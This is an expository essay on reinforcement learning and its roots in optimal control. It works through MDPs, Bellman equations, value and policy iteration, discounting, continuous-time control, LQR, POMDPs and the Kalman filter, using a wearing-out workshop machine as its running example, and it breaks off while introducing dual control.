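# Reinforcement learning as optimal control, and what it leaves out of intelligent decision making

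## Agent, environment and reward: the basic definitions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn from the results of its own actions to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to steer balloons in the stratosphere and, more recently, to train language models to reason. Much of its mathematics predates the name. In the 1950s, mathematicians and engineers developed optimal control, a theory of how to steer a changing system, such as a rocket or a chemical plant, at the lowest total cost. Reinforcement learning still uses equations from that theory.

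Some researchers see this as more than an engineering method. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) proposes it as a general description of intelligent agents, one that psychology, economics, neuroscience and control theory already largely share. In this description, an agent exchanges signals with a world and acts to maximise the sum of a reward. Whether the description is adequate, especially for agents whose tasks nobody has fixed in advance, depends a good deal on what its definitions settle before any learning starts. A very small example shows what they settle.

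### A machine that wears out

A workshop owns one machine. Each morning the machine is either good or worn, and the operator either runs it or repairs it.

| Condition today | Choice | Pays | Condition tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 2 | Good with probability ½, worn with probability ½ |
| Worn | Run | 1 | Worn |
| Good or worn | Repair | 0 | Good |

The operator is the *agent* and the machine is its *environment*. The machine's condition is the *state*, running and repairing are the *actions*, and the payment is the *reward*. The last column lists the *transition probabilities*, where p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. For example, p(worn | good, run) = ½.

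A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each action. For example, a policy could have the operator run a worn machine seven days in ten, on average, and otherwise repair it. If policies can't use chance, the operator has only four, since there are two states and two possible actions in each.

To compare policies the operator needs a measure of success over many days. Suppose the first five days bring rewards of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 2, because the machine wears out on the second day and the operator repairs it on the fourth. The plain sum is 7. But if the workshop never closes, the plain sum grows without limit under almost any sensible policy, and one infinity does not beat another. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every day of delay. The *return* is the resulting sum:

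Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the five days contribute 2 + 1.8 + 0.81 + 0 + 1.31, about 5.92. A reward of 1 every day forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. At γ = 0, the operator considers only today's reward and never repairs anything, because running gives a higher reward than repairing on any given day. Some interactions divide naturally into *episodes*, such as games of chess, each with an end and a fresh start. The plain sum of rewards is then finite, and discounting is optional.

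Because the machine wears out by chance, the return is uncertain, and what the agent tries to maximise is its expected value. The *value function* of a policy gives this expected return for each starting state. Take the policy "always run". A worn machine then pays 1 for ever, so V(worn) = 10. For a good machine,

V(good) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ V(good) + ½ V(worn)],

which gives V(good) ≈ 11.8. An equation like this one, which expresses the value of a state through the immediate reward and the values of the states that may come next, is a *Bellman equation*. Each policy has its own. Bellman's dynamic programming, a product of the 1950s, finds the best policy without going through them one at a time.

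States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Most of the field takes these definitions from the chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes" in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

### What the state has to contain

The word "Markov" stands for a condition that the workshop meets without effort. Tomorrow's odds depend on the machine's condition today and on what the operator does today. How the machine came to be in that condition makes no difference. In symbols:

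Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ)

The right side of the equation conditions on the whole past, while the left side conditions only on the last state and action. Sutton and Barto remark that this is best seen as a restriction on the state. The future can depend on the past in any way, provided that the state records every part of the past that still makes a difference.

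That reading suggests redefining the states when the condition fails. Suppose a freshly repaired machine wears out with probability ¼ on its first run and ¾ on any later one. The state "good" no longer determines the probability of wearing out, which also depends on whether the machine has run since its repair. Splitting "good" into "good and fresh" and "good and used" restores the condition but adds a third state.

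Delays can be handled the same way. If the operator's orders take effect a day late, a worn machine with a repair on order has better prospects than one without, so the state must include any pending order as well as the machine's condition. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general version for an agent that needs exactly one time step to choose its action. Adding the pending action to the state gives an ordinary MDP in which every policy produces the same states and rewards, with the same probabilities, as in the delayed problem.

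In a sense, an agent can always have a state that leaves nothing out, because it can use its whole *history*, the full sequence of actions and observations so far. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) starts from histories for this reason. In its formalism, an environment is a function that takes a history and the agent's next action and returns probabilities for the next observation, while an agent is a function from histories to probabilities of actions. An MDP is then the special case in which a short summary of the history can replace the full history.

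But the mathematics becomes useful in this special case. With two actions and two possible observations a day, there are 4¹⁰ possible histories after ten days, more than a million, and no history ever repeats. The operator who knows that only "good" and "worn" matter has two entries to fill in and sees each state repeatedly. Much of the skill in applying the framework is therefore in finding a state that contains enough information to be Markov but has few enough values that they recur. Sutton and Barto call such choices more art than science. The search is even harder when the operator cannot see the machine's condition and has to infer it from the quality of the parts, a problem that control theorists took up in the 1960s.

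### Two vocabularies

A control engineer would describe the workshop in different terms. The machine is the *plant*, the operator is the *controller*, the decision to run or repair is the *input* or *control*, and the aim is to minimise *cost*. Sutton and Barto avoided these terms because they wanted words that mean something to a wider audience. Sutton points out that psychologists have a third set, in which an organism receives stimuli and sends responses. Bertsekas (2019), who writes from the control side, includes a 26-entry dictionary in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* for readers who need to move between the two literatures. The table gives the most important entries, plus a few standard symbols and terms.

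| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | System, plant | The machine |
| Agent | Controller | The operator |
| State s | State x | Good or worn |
| Action a | Control or input u | Run or repair |
| Reward r | Cost g, with the sign reversed | 2, 1, 0 against −2, −1, 0 |
| Policy π | Control law | "Repair only when worn" |
| Value function V | Cost-to-go J, with the sign reversed | 11.8 for a good machine that always runs |
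| Discount factor γ | Discount factor α | 0.9 |

Switching from rewards to costs does not change which policy is best. To avoid negative costs, the workshop can add 2 to each and count the money it failed to earn: 0 for running a good machine, 1 for running a worn one, and 2 for a repair. This raises every policy's discounted total by 20, so their ranking stays the same. Adding a constant is safe here only because the workshop never closes. In a maze where the agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until it gets out, adding 1 to every reward would leave it no reason to get out quickly.

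The most useful entry in Bertsekas's dictionary distinguishes *planning*, which means solving the problem with a known mathematical model, from *learning*, which in its main sense means solving the same problem without an explicit one. An operator who has read the wear probabilities in the manual can plan, while one who has lost the manual has to run the machine and learn from what happens. Both are looking for the same policy, which is what people mean when they call reinforcement learning a form of optimal control.

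The two fields developed around different examples. In one of Bertsekas's control examples, a piece of material passes through a row of ovens. The state is its temperature, the control is the heat applied in each oven, and the cost is the energy used plus a penalty for missing a target temperature at the end. All these quantities are continuous, and a formula gives the new temperature. Control theorists usually write xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where w is a random disturbance, while reinforcement learning researchers usually write a probability for each next state.

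Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, argues that this puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, and that the framework it inherited from discrete MDPs suits only a narrow class of problems. For the workshop, the two forms carry the same information, with w as a coin toss. For a warehouse, tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus demand, which takes one line as a formula but an enormous table as a list of probabilities. Powell is right that the formula is more convenient, but it still has a state, a decision, a rule of change and a quantity to add up over time. Later critics criticized these shared ingredients.

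### What the definition takes for granted

Sutton and Barto say that solving an MDP exactly requires accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computation and states that really are Markov, and that these assumptions rarely hold in practice. Solving backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Defining the problem as an MDP in the first place requires further assumptions, which are easier to miss because a workshop with one machine naturally satisfies them.

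Reinforcement learning separates the agent sharply from its environment. Sutton and Barto place anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily in the environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. In their example of a robot that collects empty cans, the state is the charge of the robot's battery. The boundary marks the limit of what the agent controls, not of what it knows or of its body, and it can be drawn in different places. A driver's actions, for example, might be muscle twitches, turns of the wheel or choices of destination. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries and that important quantities change with the one chosen. Wherever the boundary is drawn, though, the agent's own decision-making is never treated as something that can wear out. Work on agents that are physically part of the world they act on has questioned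 this since the 2000s.

The reward also comes from outside the agent. Someone else decides that a day with a good machine is worth 2, and the operator cannot change that value. Sutton and Barto insist on this even when the agent's own body computes the reward, because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it would have no task left. Whoever sets the reward is therefore responsible for stating the goal correctly. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. The practice rests on Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the field's unexamined commitments, but grant that Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and that it has served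 the field well. Others have tried to establish exactly which goals it excludes.

The definition also assumes that the transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), stay constant over time. A good machine has the same probability of wearing out, ½, this year and next. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems, adopts such stationary dynamics as its default, as most of the literature does. The probabilities depend on the state and action, but not on the agent's policy. A repair firm that raised its prices because it had worked out how the operator decides would therefore fall outside the definition, unless the state included the firm's knowledge. Later work questioned both assumptions.

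The machine also stays as it is while the operator thinks. An MDP counts decisions, not seconds, so an hour of deliberation affects the return no more than none does, unless the designer adds thinking time to the model. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) traces objections to this back to Travnik and colleagues in 2018. It keeps the MDP and its return and changes only the agent, which becomes a procedure that runs while the environment moves on. Ignoring thinking time can sharply reduce performance. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play the video games Frogger and Snake in versions that stood still until it had finished reasoning. They then let the games run on their own clock, measured in tokens, the word fragments that the model produces. When the interval between moves of the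 game shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost at least 97% of its reward on every task. A model that they had trained under the clock, with new observations arriving in the middle of its reasoning, lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on an unfamiliar one.

Last, there is a best policy, and learning could stop once the agent finds it. For finite MDPs with discounting, it is a theorem that at least one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any other rule, including rules that use the entire history. One of the four such policies in the workshop must therefore be optimal, and an operator who has found it has nothing more to learn. Abel and colleagues object that this has taught the field to treat learning as finding a solution and then stopping, when it could also mean adapting without end. Bowling and Elelimy go further and hold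 that the environments of interest for a continual learner should have no fixed optimal policy at all. Sutton and Barto's textbook takes a weaker position than the one these critics attack. They write that an agent is always trying to increase its reward, and that trying to maximise a quantity does not mean ever reaching the maximum. Yet the usual test problems, from board games to Atari, do have a point at which an agent has learned enough, and researchers have mostly built agents to reach it.

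## Bellman's dynamic programming and optimal control, 1950s and 1960s

With two states and two actions, the workshop's operator has four policies to compare. With a hundred states there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one. Richard Bellman, a mathematician who began studying multistage decisions at the RAND Corporation in 1949, found a way to identify the best policy without checking every one. He called it dynamic programming, using "programming" in its older sense of planning.

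### The principle of optimality

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argues that a rule giving today's decision from today's state is enough. The more obvious method is to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and choose the sequence with the largest. Bellman thought that this method demanded too much information, since later decisions don't need to be known in advance. For thirty days in the workshop, it means comparing 2³⁰ sequences, about a billion. Even the best of them would be a poor plan, because a sequence fixed in advance cannot react to the day on which the machine happens to wear out.

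Bellman built the theory on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and decision were, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the problem that starts from the resulting state. If another policy did better from that state onwards, switching to it there would raise the return of the whole plan, so the original plan would not be optimal. The argument requires rewards that add up over time and a state that contains everything relevant to the future. When a colleague objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise," according to the memoirs excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*.

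The equation that follows from it is precise. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. An action a brings an expected reward r(s, a) today and leads to some state s′ tomorrow, from which the agent can get at most V\*(s′), discounted by one day. The best action makes the total as large as possible:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. It differs from the Bellman equation of a single policy only in the "max", but the "max" makes it nonlinear, so simple elimination no longer solves it. For the workshop it becomes a pair of equations, with running as the first option in each and repairing as the second:

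V\*(good) = max { 2 + γ[½V\*(good) + ½V\*(worn)], γV\*(good) }

V\*(worn) = max { 1 + γV\*(worn), γV\*(good) }

Repairing a good machine earns nothing and doesn't change its condition, so it is never worth doing. The remaining decision is what to do with a worn machine.

### Working backwards

If the workshop has a closing date, the operator can work backward from the last day, when running is always best because there are no later days to consider. That gives the values with one day left. Putting them into the right-hand side of the equations gives the values with two days left, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the calculation goes as follows.

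| Days left | Value if good | Worn: run | Worn: repair | Better choice when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Run |
| 2 | 3.35 | 1.90 | 1.80 | Run |
| 3 | 4.36 | 2.71 | 3.02 | Repair |
| 4 | 5.32 | 3.71 | 3.93 | Repair |
| 5 | 6.16 | 4.53 | 4.79 | Repair |
| No closing date | 13.79 | 12.17 | 12.41 | Repair |

A repair takes two further days to pay for itself, so the operator should stop repairing just before the end. Solving the thirty-day problem this way takes 30 × 2 × 2 = 120 small calculations, instead of a comparison of a billion sequences. Kappen points out in *An introduction to stochastic control theory, path integrals and reinforcement learning* that, in general, the work grows only in proportion to the number of days. It also grows in proportion to the number of states and actions.

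If a workshop never closes, the calculation has no last day to start from. *Value iteration* applies the same steps to any initial guess at the values, such as zero everywhere. It puts the guess into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats.

This works because each update shrinks errors. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in every state and γ is 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after an update. For a given action, today's reward is the same under both guesses, and the rest is γ times an average of tomorrow's values. Those averages differ by at most 10, so multiplying by 0.9 reduces the gap to at most 9. Choosing the best action cannot widen it, because the maxima of two lists differ by no more than their matching entries do. Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. Because each update multiplies the largest gap between any two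 guesses by at most γ, there can be only one solution, and value iteration approaches it from any start. Lloyd Shapley had used a contraction in the same way in 1953 for stochastic games, in which several players' moves jointly determine the next state. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* describes an MDP as a stochastic game with a single player.

The contraction also limits how many rounds the calculation needs. In the workshop example, starting from a guess of zero, 69 rounds are enough to guarantee values within 0.01 of the true ones. If γ were 0.99, the same guarantee would take about 950 rounds.

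### Why a simple rule is enough

An operator gains nothing by keeping records or choosing actions at random, and the proof is short. Choosing one action in each state that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation for V\* gives a policy that is *deterministic*, since it never uses chance, and *stationary*, since it is the same every day. V\* solves this policy's own Bellman equation, which also has only one solution, so the policy earns exactly V\*.

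Under any rule for choosing actions, today's expected reward plus γ times the expected V\* of tomorrow's state is at most V\* of today's state, because V\* already assumes the best action and choosing randomly between actions only averages their results. Applying this inequality repeatedly for n days shows that the rule's expected discounted rewards over those days, plus γⁿ times the expected V\* of the state on day n, are at most V\* of the starting state. As n grows, γⁿ goes to zero, so the rule's total expected return is at most V\* of the starting state.

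The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give the intuition for why the rule need not change with time: the problem from tomorrow onwards looks the same as the problem from today. David Blackwell, a statistician, credited a 1960 book by Ronald Howard with solving the finite discounted problem. According to Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive of mathematicians' work, Blackwell later proved more generally that any dynamic programming problem with an optimal policy has one that is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time. For the finite case, *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the optimality equations and of the existence of an optimal stationary deterministic policy.

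### Improving the policy directly

In the table above, the best choice for a worn machine stops changing by the third row, while the values are still far from their limits. The operator needs the values only to find a policy, so it makes sense to work on policies directly. Bellman (1953) already used this approach, which he called approximation in strategy space, in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, and Howard's book turned it into the standard algorithm, *policy iteration*.

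Policy iteration alternates two steps. The first computes the exact values of the current policy, which requires solving only linear equations. The second checks, in every state, whether taking a different action today and returning to the current policy tomorrow would be better. Suppose the operator starts with "always run", at γ = 0.9. A good machine is then worth 11.8 and a worn one 10. Repairing a worn machine today would give 0.9 × 11.8 = 10.6, which is better than 10, so the operator switches to repairing worn machines. Under the new policy, a good machine is worth 13.8 and a worn one 12.4. No further change helps, so the algorithm stops.

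The new policy can't be worse than the old one. Using the new actions for one day and the old ones afterwards is at least as good as using the old ones throughout, and by the same reasoning, so is using the new ones for two days, three days and so on. If no action offers an improvement, the current values satisfy the optimality equation and the policy is optimal. There are finitely many policies and the algorithm never repeats one, so it must end.

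When the discount factor γ is fixed, the number of arithmetic operations that Howard's policy iteration algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. But the bound gets worse as γ approaches 1. For deterministic problems, where each action leads to a single known state, researchers had hoped for a polynomial bound that didn't depend on γ. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that there is none. They built problems with at most two actions per state in which certain states act as the digits of a binary counter, so that Howard's algorithm goes through exponentially many policies before it finds the best one. This happens because the algorithm changes all the states at once, using values that don't account for the other changes. An older rule due to George Dantzig changes only the state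 with the largest improvement and then recomputes the values, and it needs only polynomially many steps on the same class of problems. The counterexamples use discount factors extremely close to 1, so they are no reason to avoid Howard's algorithm on ordinary problems.

### The discount factor is part of the goal

For γ = 0.9, the workshop's optimal policy is to run the machine while it is good and repair it when it is worn. A different discount factor can change this policy.

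| γ | Always run (good, worn) | Repair when worn (good, worn) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33, 2.00 | 3.20, 1.60 | Always run |
| 2/3 | 4.50, 3.00 | 4.50, 3.00 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 11.82, 10.00 | 13.79, 12.41 | Repair when worn |

The best choice for a worn machine changes at the value of γ where running it and repairing it are worth the same. Running it forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so repairing it is worth the same only if a good machine is worth 1/(γ(1 − γ)). Substituting both values into the equation for a good machine gives 3γ² − 5γ + 2 = 0, whose solutions are 2/3 and 1. The operator should run a worn machine when γ is below 2/3 and repair it when γ is between 2/3 and 1.

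One way to understand the threshold is to read γ as the chance that the workshop is still open tomorrow. *Discounted MDP* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) uses this interpretation when it treats the discounted problem as one with a random end. The expected number of days of business, including today, is two when γ is 0.5, three when it is 2/3, and ten when it is 0.9. A repair gives up a day's income for the sake of later income, so it makes sense only if the workshop is likely to stay open for enough days.

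Two operators can thus agree on every fact about the machine and on each day's reward, yet make opposite decisions about a worn machine without either being mistaken. Their goals differ only in γ, so the discount factor is as much a part of the goal as the rewards are.

In practice people often choose it for other reasons. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, introduces discounting as a mathematical convenience that yields a simple Bellman equation, and observes that it then becomes one more setting that engineers must tune to keep their methods stable. An engineer who lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.5 to stabilise a computation has also given the workshop a different task. (Decision theorists have looked for axioms that would justify a particular way of discounting, a matter that belongs with the question of which goals a reward can express.)

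Endless streams of rewards can also be compared by their long-run average, without discounting. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, the paper that gave these problems their name, Bellman (1957) did not discount rewards and studied how the best total grows with the number of stages. He proved that, if the states are sufficiently connected, it grows at a constant rate, which is the highest average reward per stage that any policy can sustain. A workshop that repairs worn machines has a good machine two days in three and earns an average reward of 4/3 a day, against 1 for a workshop that never repairs, so repairing is clearly right by this standard. But a long-run average gives no weight to rewards in any limited period, however long, so using it also implies a preference about time.

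### Continuous time: a rule or a path

Rockets and chemical plants do not wait for the next morning. Their state x changes continuously, at a rate f(x, u) that depends on the control u, and costs build up at a rate R(x, u), with a final cost φ(x) at the end time T. Let J(t, x) be the lowest cost still to come from state x at time t. Bellman's argument applies to a very short interval dt:

J(t, x) = min over u of [ R(x, u) dt + J(t + dt, x + f(x, u) dt) ]

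For small dt, the last term is J(t, x) plus (∂J/∂t) dt plus (∂J/∂x) f(x, u) dt. J(t, x) then cancels on both sides, and dividing by dt leaves

−∂J/∂t = min over u of [ R(x, u) + (∂J/∂x) f(x, u) ], with J(T, x) = φ(x).

This is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*. The derivative ∂J/∂x is the extra future cost per unit increase in the state, and the best control minimizes the current cost plus this derivative times the state's rate of change. Bellman gave a version of the equation in his 1954 paper and derived from it the Euler equation of the calculus of variations, the classical tool for finding optimal curves. Random disturbances add one term, half their variance rate times the second derivative of J. The solution gives the best control for every state and time, but finding it is hard because it requires solving a partial differential equation over the whole state space, including states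 the system will never visit.

In Moscow, also in the 1950s, Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed an alternative that follows a single path. It replaces the unknown function J with a variable λ(t), which depends on time alone and measures how quickly J changes with the state along that path. The state moves according to f, λ changes at the rate −∂H/∂x, where H = R + λf, and the control minimizes H at every moment. With the signs reversed, the control maximizes H, hence the name *maximum principle*. The state and λ follow ordinary differential equations, which are far easier to handle in many dimensions than an equation for J. However, the state is known at the start and λ only at the end, so a solver has to find a path that satisfies both conditions.

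Kappen illustrates such a plan with a mass on a spring. The mass starts at rest at height 0. A motor can push it up or down with a force of at most 1, and the aim is to have the mass as high as possible after exactly one full swing. The best plan is to push at full force, down for the first half of the swing and up for the second, which lifts the mass to 4. Pushing up the whole time would bring it back to 0.

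The two approaches have different weaknesses. Pontryagin's conditions are necessary, but a path that meets them may not be optimal. *Forward-Backward Sweep Method for the System of HJB-FP Equations*, which studies controllers with limited memory, proves that in its setting the conditions are also sufficient if the expected value of H is convex. Kappen notes that Pontryagin's method has no obvious extension to random disturbances. Bellman's equation needs derivatives of J, and J may have kinks. *Unification Theory of Optimal Life Histories and Linear Demographic Models* recounts that this was seen as a drawback until the 1980s, when mathematicians found a weaker notion of solution that allows kinks.

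### A problem with an exact answer

Bellman's method gives a formula for one important family of problems, the *linear quadratic regulator*, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and the control, and the cost is quadratic in both. In the simplest case, back in discrete time, the next state is x′ = x + u and the cost is x² + u² at every step, with no discounting. Here x might be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane and u a correction, so the cost penalizes both large deviations and large corrections.

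Guess that the lowest total cost from x has the form px², for some number p. The Bellman equation is then

px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + p(x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −[p/(1 + p)]x. Putting this back and dividing by x² leaves

p = 1 + p/(1 + p), or p² − p − 1 = 0.

This is the *Riccati equation* of the problem. A cost cannot be negative, so p is the positive root, 1.618, the golden ratio. The best control is u = −0.618x, and engineers call 0.618 the *feedback gain*. Each step removes about 62% of the deviation. Value iteration converges to the same p, starting from p = 0 and giving 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and 1.618. It needs no discount factor because the control drives the cost of each step towards zero.

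The example also shows why a rule handles disturbances better than a fixed plan. From x = 1, the best plan is the list of corrections −0.618, −0.236, −0.090, .... If nothing disturbs the vehicle, the rule u = −0.618x gives the same corrections. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the vehicle one unit sideways after the first step, from 0.382 to 1.382. The corrections still on the list add up to only −0.382, so a driver who follows it ends up one unit off centre and stays there, with a penalty of 1 at every step. The rule bases each correction on the current position, so it steers the vehicle back towards the centre from 1.382. Bellman came to see this as the central point. In the memoirs that Dreyfus excerpts, he describes a policy as the mathematical form of what engineers meant by feedback control, and admits that he should have applied dynamic programming to control several years before he did.

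Recht gives the general formulas, in which matrices replace p and the gain. Random disturbances raise the achievable cost in these problems but leave the best gain unchanged. The best gain does depend on the cost function, which the engineer chooses. If the penalty on corrections is 10u² instead of u², the gain falls from 0.618 to 0.27. Recht describes the design of cost functions as something of an art, in which engineers adjust them until the controller behaves as they want. Much successful optimal control has depended on this adjustment, which is rather different from optimising a given goal.

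### The curse of dimensionality

Most problems have no such formula and need a table of values, which grows quickly with the number of variables in the state. The motivating example in Bellman's 1957 paper was a machine much like the workshop's, but with k separate sources of failure. Its state was a list of k numbers, one for each source, counting the items produced since that source was last inspected. If each number can take 100 values, a machine with one source of failure has 100 states, one with three has a million, and one with ten has 10²⁰, about as many as backgammon and far too many for the computers of the time.

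Bellman used the term *curse of dimensionality* for the exponential growth in the number of states as more quantities are needed to describe the system. His method removed exponential growth in the number of days, but not this growth. Continuous states have the same problem, since a computer has to divide each quantity into small steps. The linear quadratic regulator is an exception, but only because the shape of its value function is known in advance. With 100 state variables, that function is described by a symmetric matrix with 5,050 distinct entries, while a table with only ten steps per variable would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Later methods that fit an approximate value function, often from sampled experience, also depend on some assumption about its shape.

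### What the user had to supply

Within these limits the theory was very successful. Kappen notes that linear quadratic control is routinely used to hold chemical plants near a chosen operating point, and Bellman's 1954 paper listed factory maintenance, stock-keeping and investment among the problems that fitted his equations. Each of these uses required a good deal of work before anyone could apply the mathematics. For the workshop, someone has to know that a good machine wears out with probability ½, decide what each day is worth and how much weight to give the future, and be able to tell each morning whether the machine is good or worn.

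In passages that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman wrote that control theory tacitly assumes that its user understands cause and effect, knows the objective and duration of the process, knows what to observe, and can measure the state as accurately as necessary. He added that none of these assumptions holds everywhere in the real world. He thought that in problems involving whole societies, people could not predict the consequences of decisions or even state their objectives with reasonable precision. He planned to begin with fully known systems and relax the assumptions one stage at a time, starting with random disturbances whose probabilities the controller knows.

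## Acting when the state or the model is unknown, 1960 to the 1990s

Control theorists next dropped the assumption that the controller can see the state. Suppose the workshop's operator can no longer examine the machine, and can't infer its condition from the daily payments because the accounts arrive only at the end of the year. The only clue is one sample part at the end of each day the machine runs. The sample is defective one time in ten if the machine ends the day good, and four times in ten if it ends the day worn. An MDP with a hidden state and observations of this kind is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP.

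### The belief as a state

Just after a repair, the operator knows that the machine is good. After one day of running, it is good or worn with probability ½ each. The probability that it is good and the sample is defective is ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability that it is worn and the sample is defective is ½ × 0.4 = 0.20. If the sample is defective, the machine is therefore good with probability 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If the sample is sound, the same calculation gives 0.6. After a second day and a second sound sample, the probability falls to 0.39, because the extra day of wear lowers it more than the sound sample raises it.

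This is Bayes' rule, and it works for any number of states. Let b(s) be the probability that the present state is s, and let q(o | s′, a) be the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The new probability of s′ is

b′(s′) = q(o | s′, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the old states s and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The full list of these probabilities is the *belief state*.

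A sample part on its own is a poor state, since a sound part means one thing after a repair and another after ten days of running. The belief has no such defect. Tomorrow's belief depends only on today's belief, the action and the next observation, and the odds of each observation depend only on today's belief and the action. Beliefs therefore satisfy the Markov condition, and a POMDP is an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Charlotte Striebel with the proof that the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the decision. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, was among the first to formulate the control problem this way. Bellman's equation becomes

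V\*(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V\*(b′) ],

with the first sum over states and the second over observations.

The workshop's state is now b, the probability that the machine is good. Since b can be any number between 0 and 1, a table with one row per state is impossible. But if the workshop has a closing date, the calculation still has a simple form. As before, γ = 0.9.

| Days left | Value of running today | Value of repairing today | Better choice |
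|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + b | 0 | Run |
| 2 | 1.9 + 1.45b | 1.8 | Run |
| 3 | 2.71 + 1.65b | 3.02 | Repair if b is below 0.185 |

Each entry is a straight line in b, and the best value with three days left is the higher of two lines. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that the optimal value of every finite POMDP with finitely many decisions left is likewise a convex function made of flat pieces. An algorithm can therefore store the pieces instead of a value for each of the infinitely many beliefs. Their example was also a machine-maintenance problem.

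Each piece is the value of one contingency plan: an action for today and, for each possible observation, a plan from tomorrow onward. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans for one day, 8 for two days, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Most are not the best plan at any belief, so an algorithm can drop them, and the table leaves them out. How many remain depends on the problem.

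### When estimation and control separate

In one famous case, a hidden state makes almost no difference to the control rule. An example is the vehicle from the previous section with a random gust w added at every step, so that its position changes by x′ = x + u + w. The driver sees only a noisy reading of the position, y = x + v. The gust w and the noise v are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the driver aims to keep the average of x² + u² low.

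The driver's belief is then also Gaussian, so a best estimate x̂ and a variance describe it fully. If the predicted position has variance P, a reading reduces it to P/(1 + P), and the next gust adds 1. In the long run P = 1 + P/(1 + P). This is the same Riccati equation as in the control problem, so its solution is also 1.618. After each reading, the driver should move the estimate 61.8% of the way from the predicted position to the measured one. This procedure is the *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

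The best control is u = −0.618x̂, the same rule as when the position is visible, but with the estimate x̂ in place of the true position x. The expected value of x² equals x̂² plus the variance of the estimate. Steering does not affect that variance, because it shifts the true position and the estimate by the same known amount. The uncertainty therefore adds a fixed cost that no action can reduce, and the remaining problem is the same as when the position is visible. Engineers call this the *separation principle*, because one person can design the estimator and another the controller. The lecture notes *Finite State Space Problems* point out that the filter is then the harder half of the work.

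The workshop example shows why this doesn't carry over. With three days left, after a repair and two sound samples, the machine is more likely worn than good (b = 0.39). An operator who acted on the most likely state would repair it, which is worth 3.02, but running it is worth 3.36. Repairing a machine that turns out to be good wastes more than running one that turns out to be worn, so the operator needs the whole belief, not only the most likely state.

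Separation also fails when some actions bring better information than others. An operator might pay for an inspection, or run the machine hard for an hour to see whether it rattles. When the system is nonlinear or the noise is not Gaussian, control actions usually affect what the controller learns. Riordon's *Adaptive Control of Discrete State Markov Processes* (1967) called the search for an optimal feedback policy in such cases "more or less intractable", and divided the state and the controls into discrete steps to avoid it.

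### Actions that also inform

In the early 1960s the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum gave the name *dual control* to problems in which an action both steers a system and reveals something about it. The two purposes can conflict, most obviously when the system's workings are unknown.

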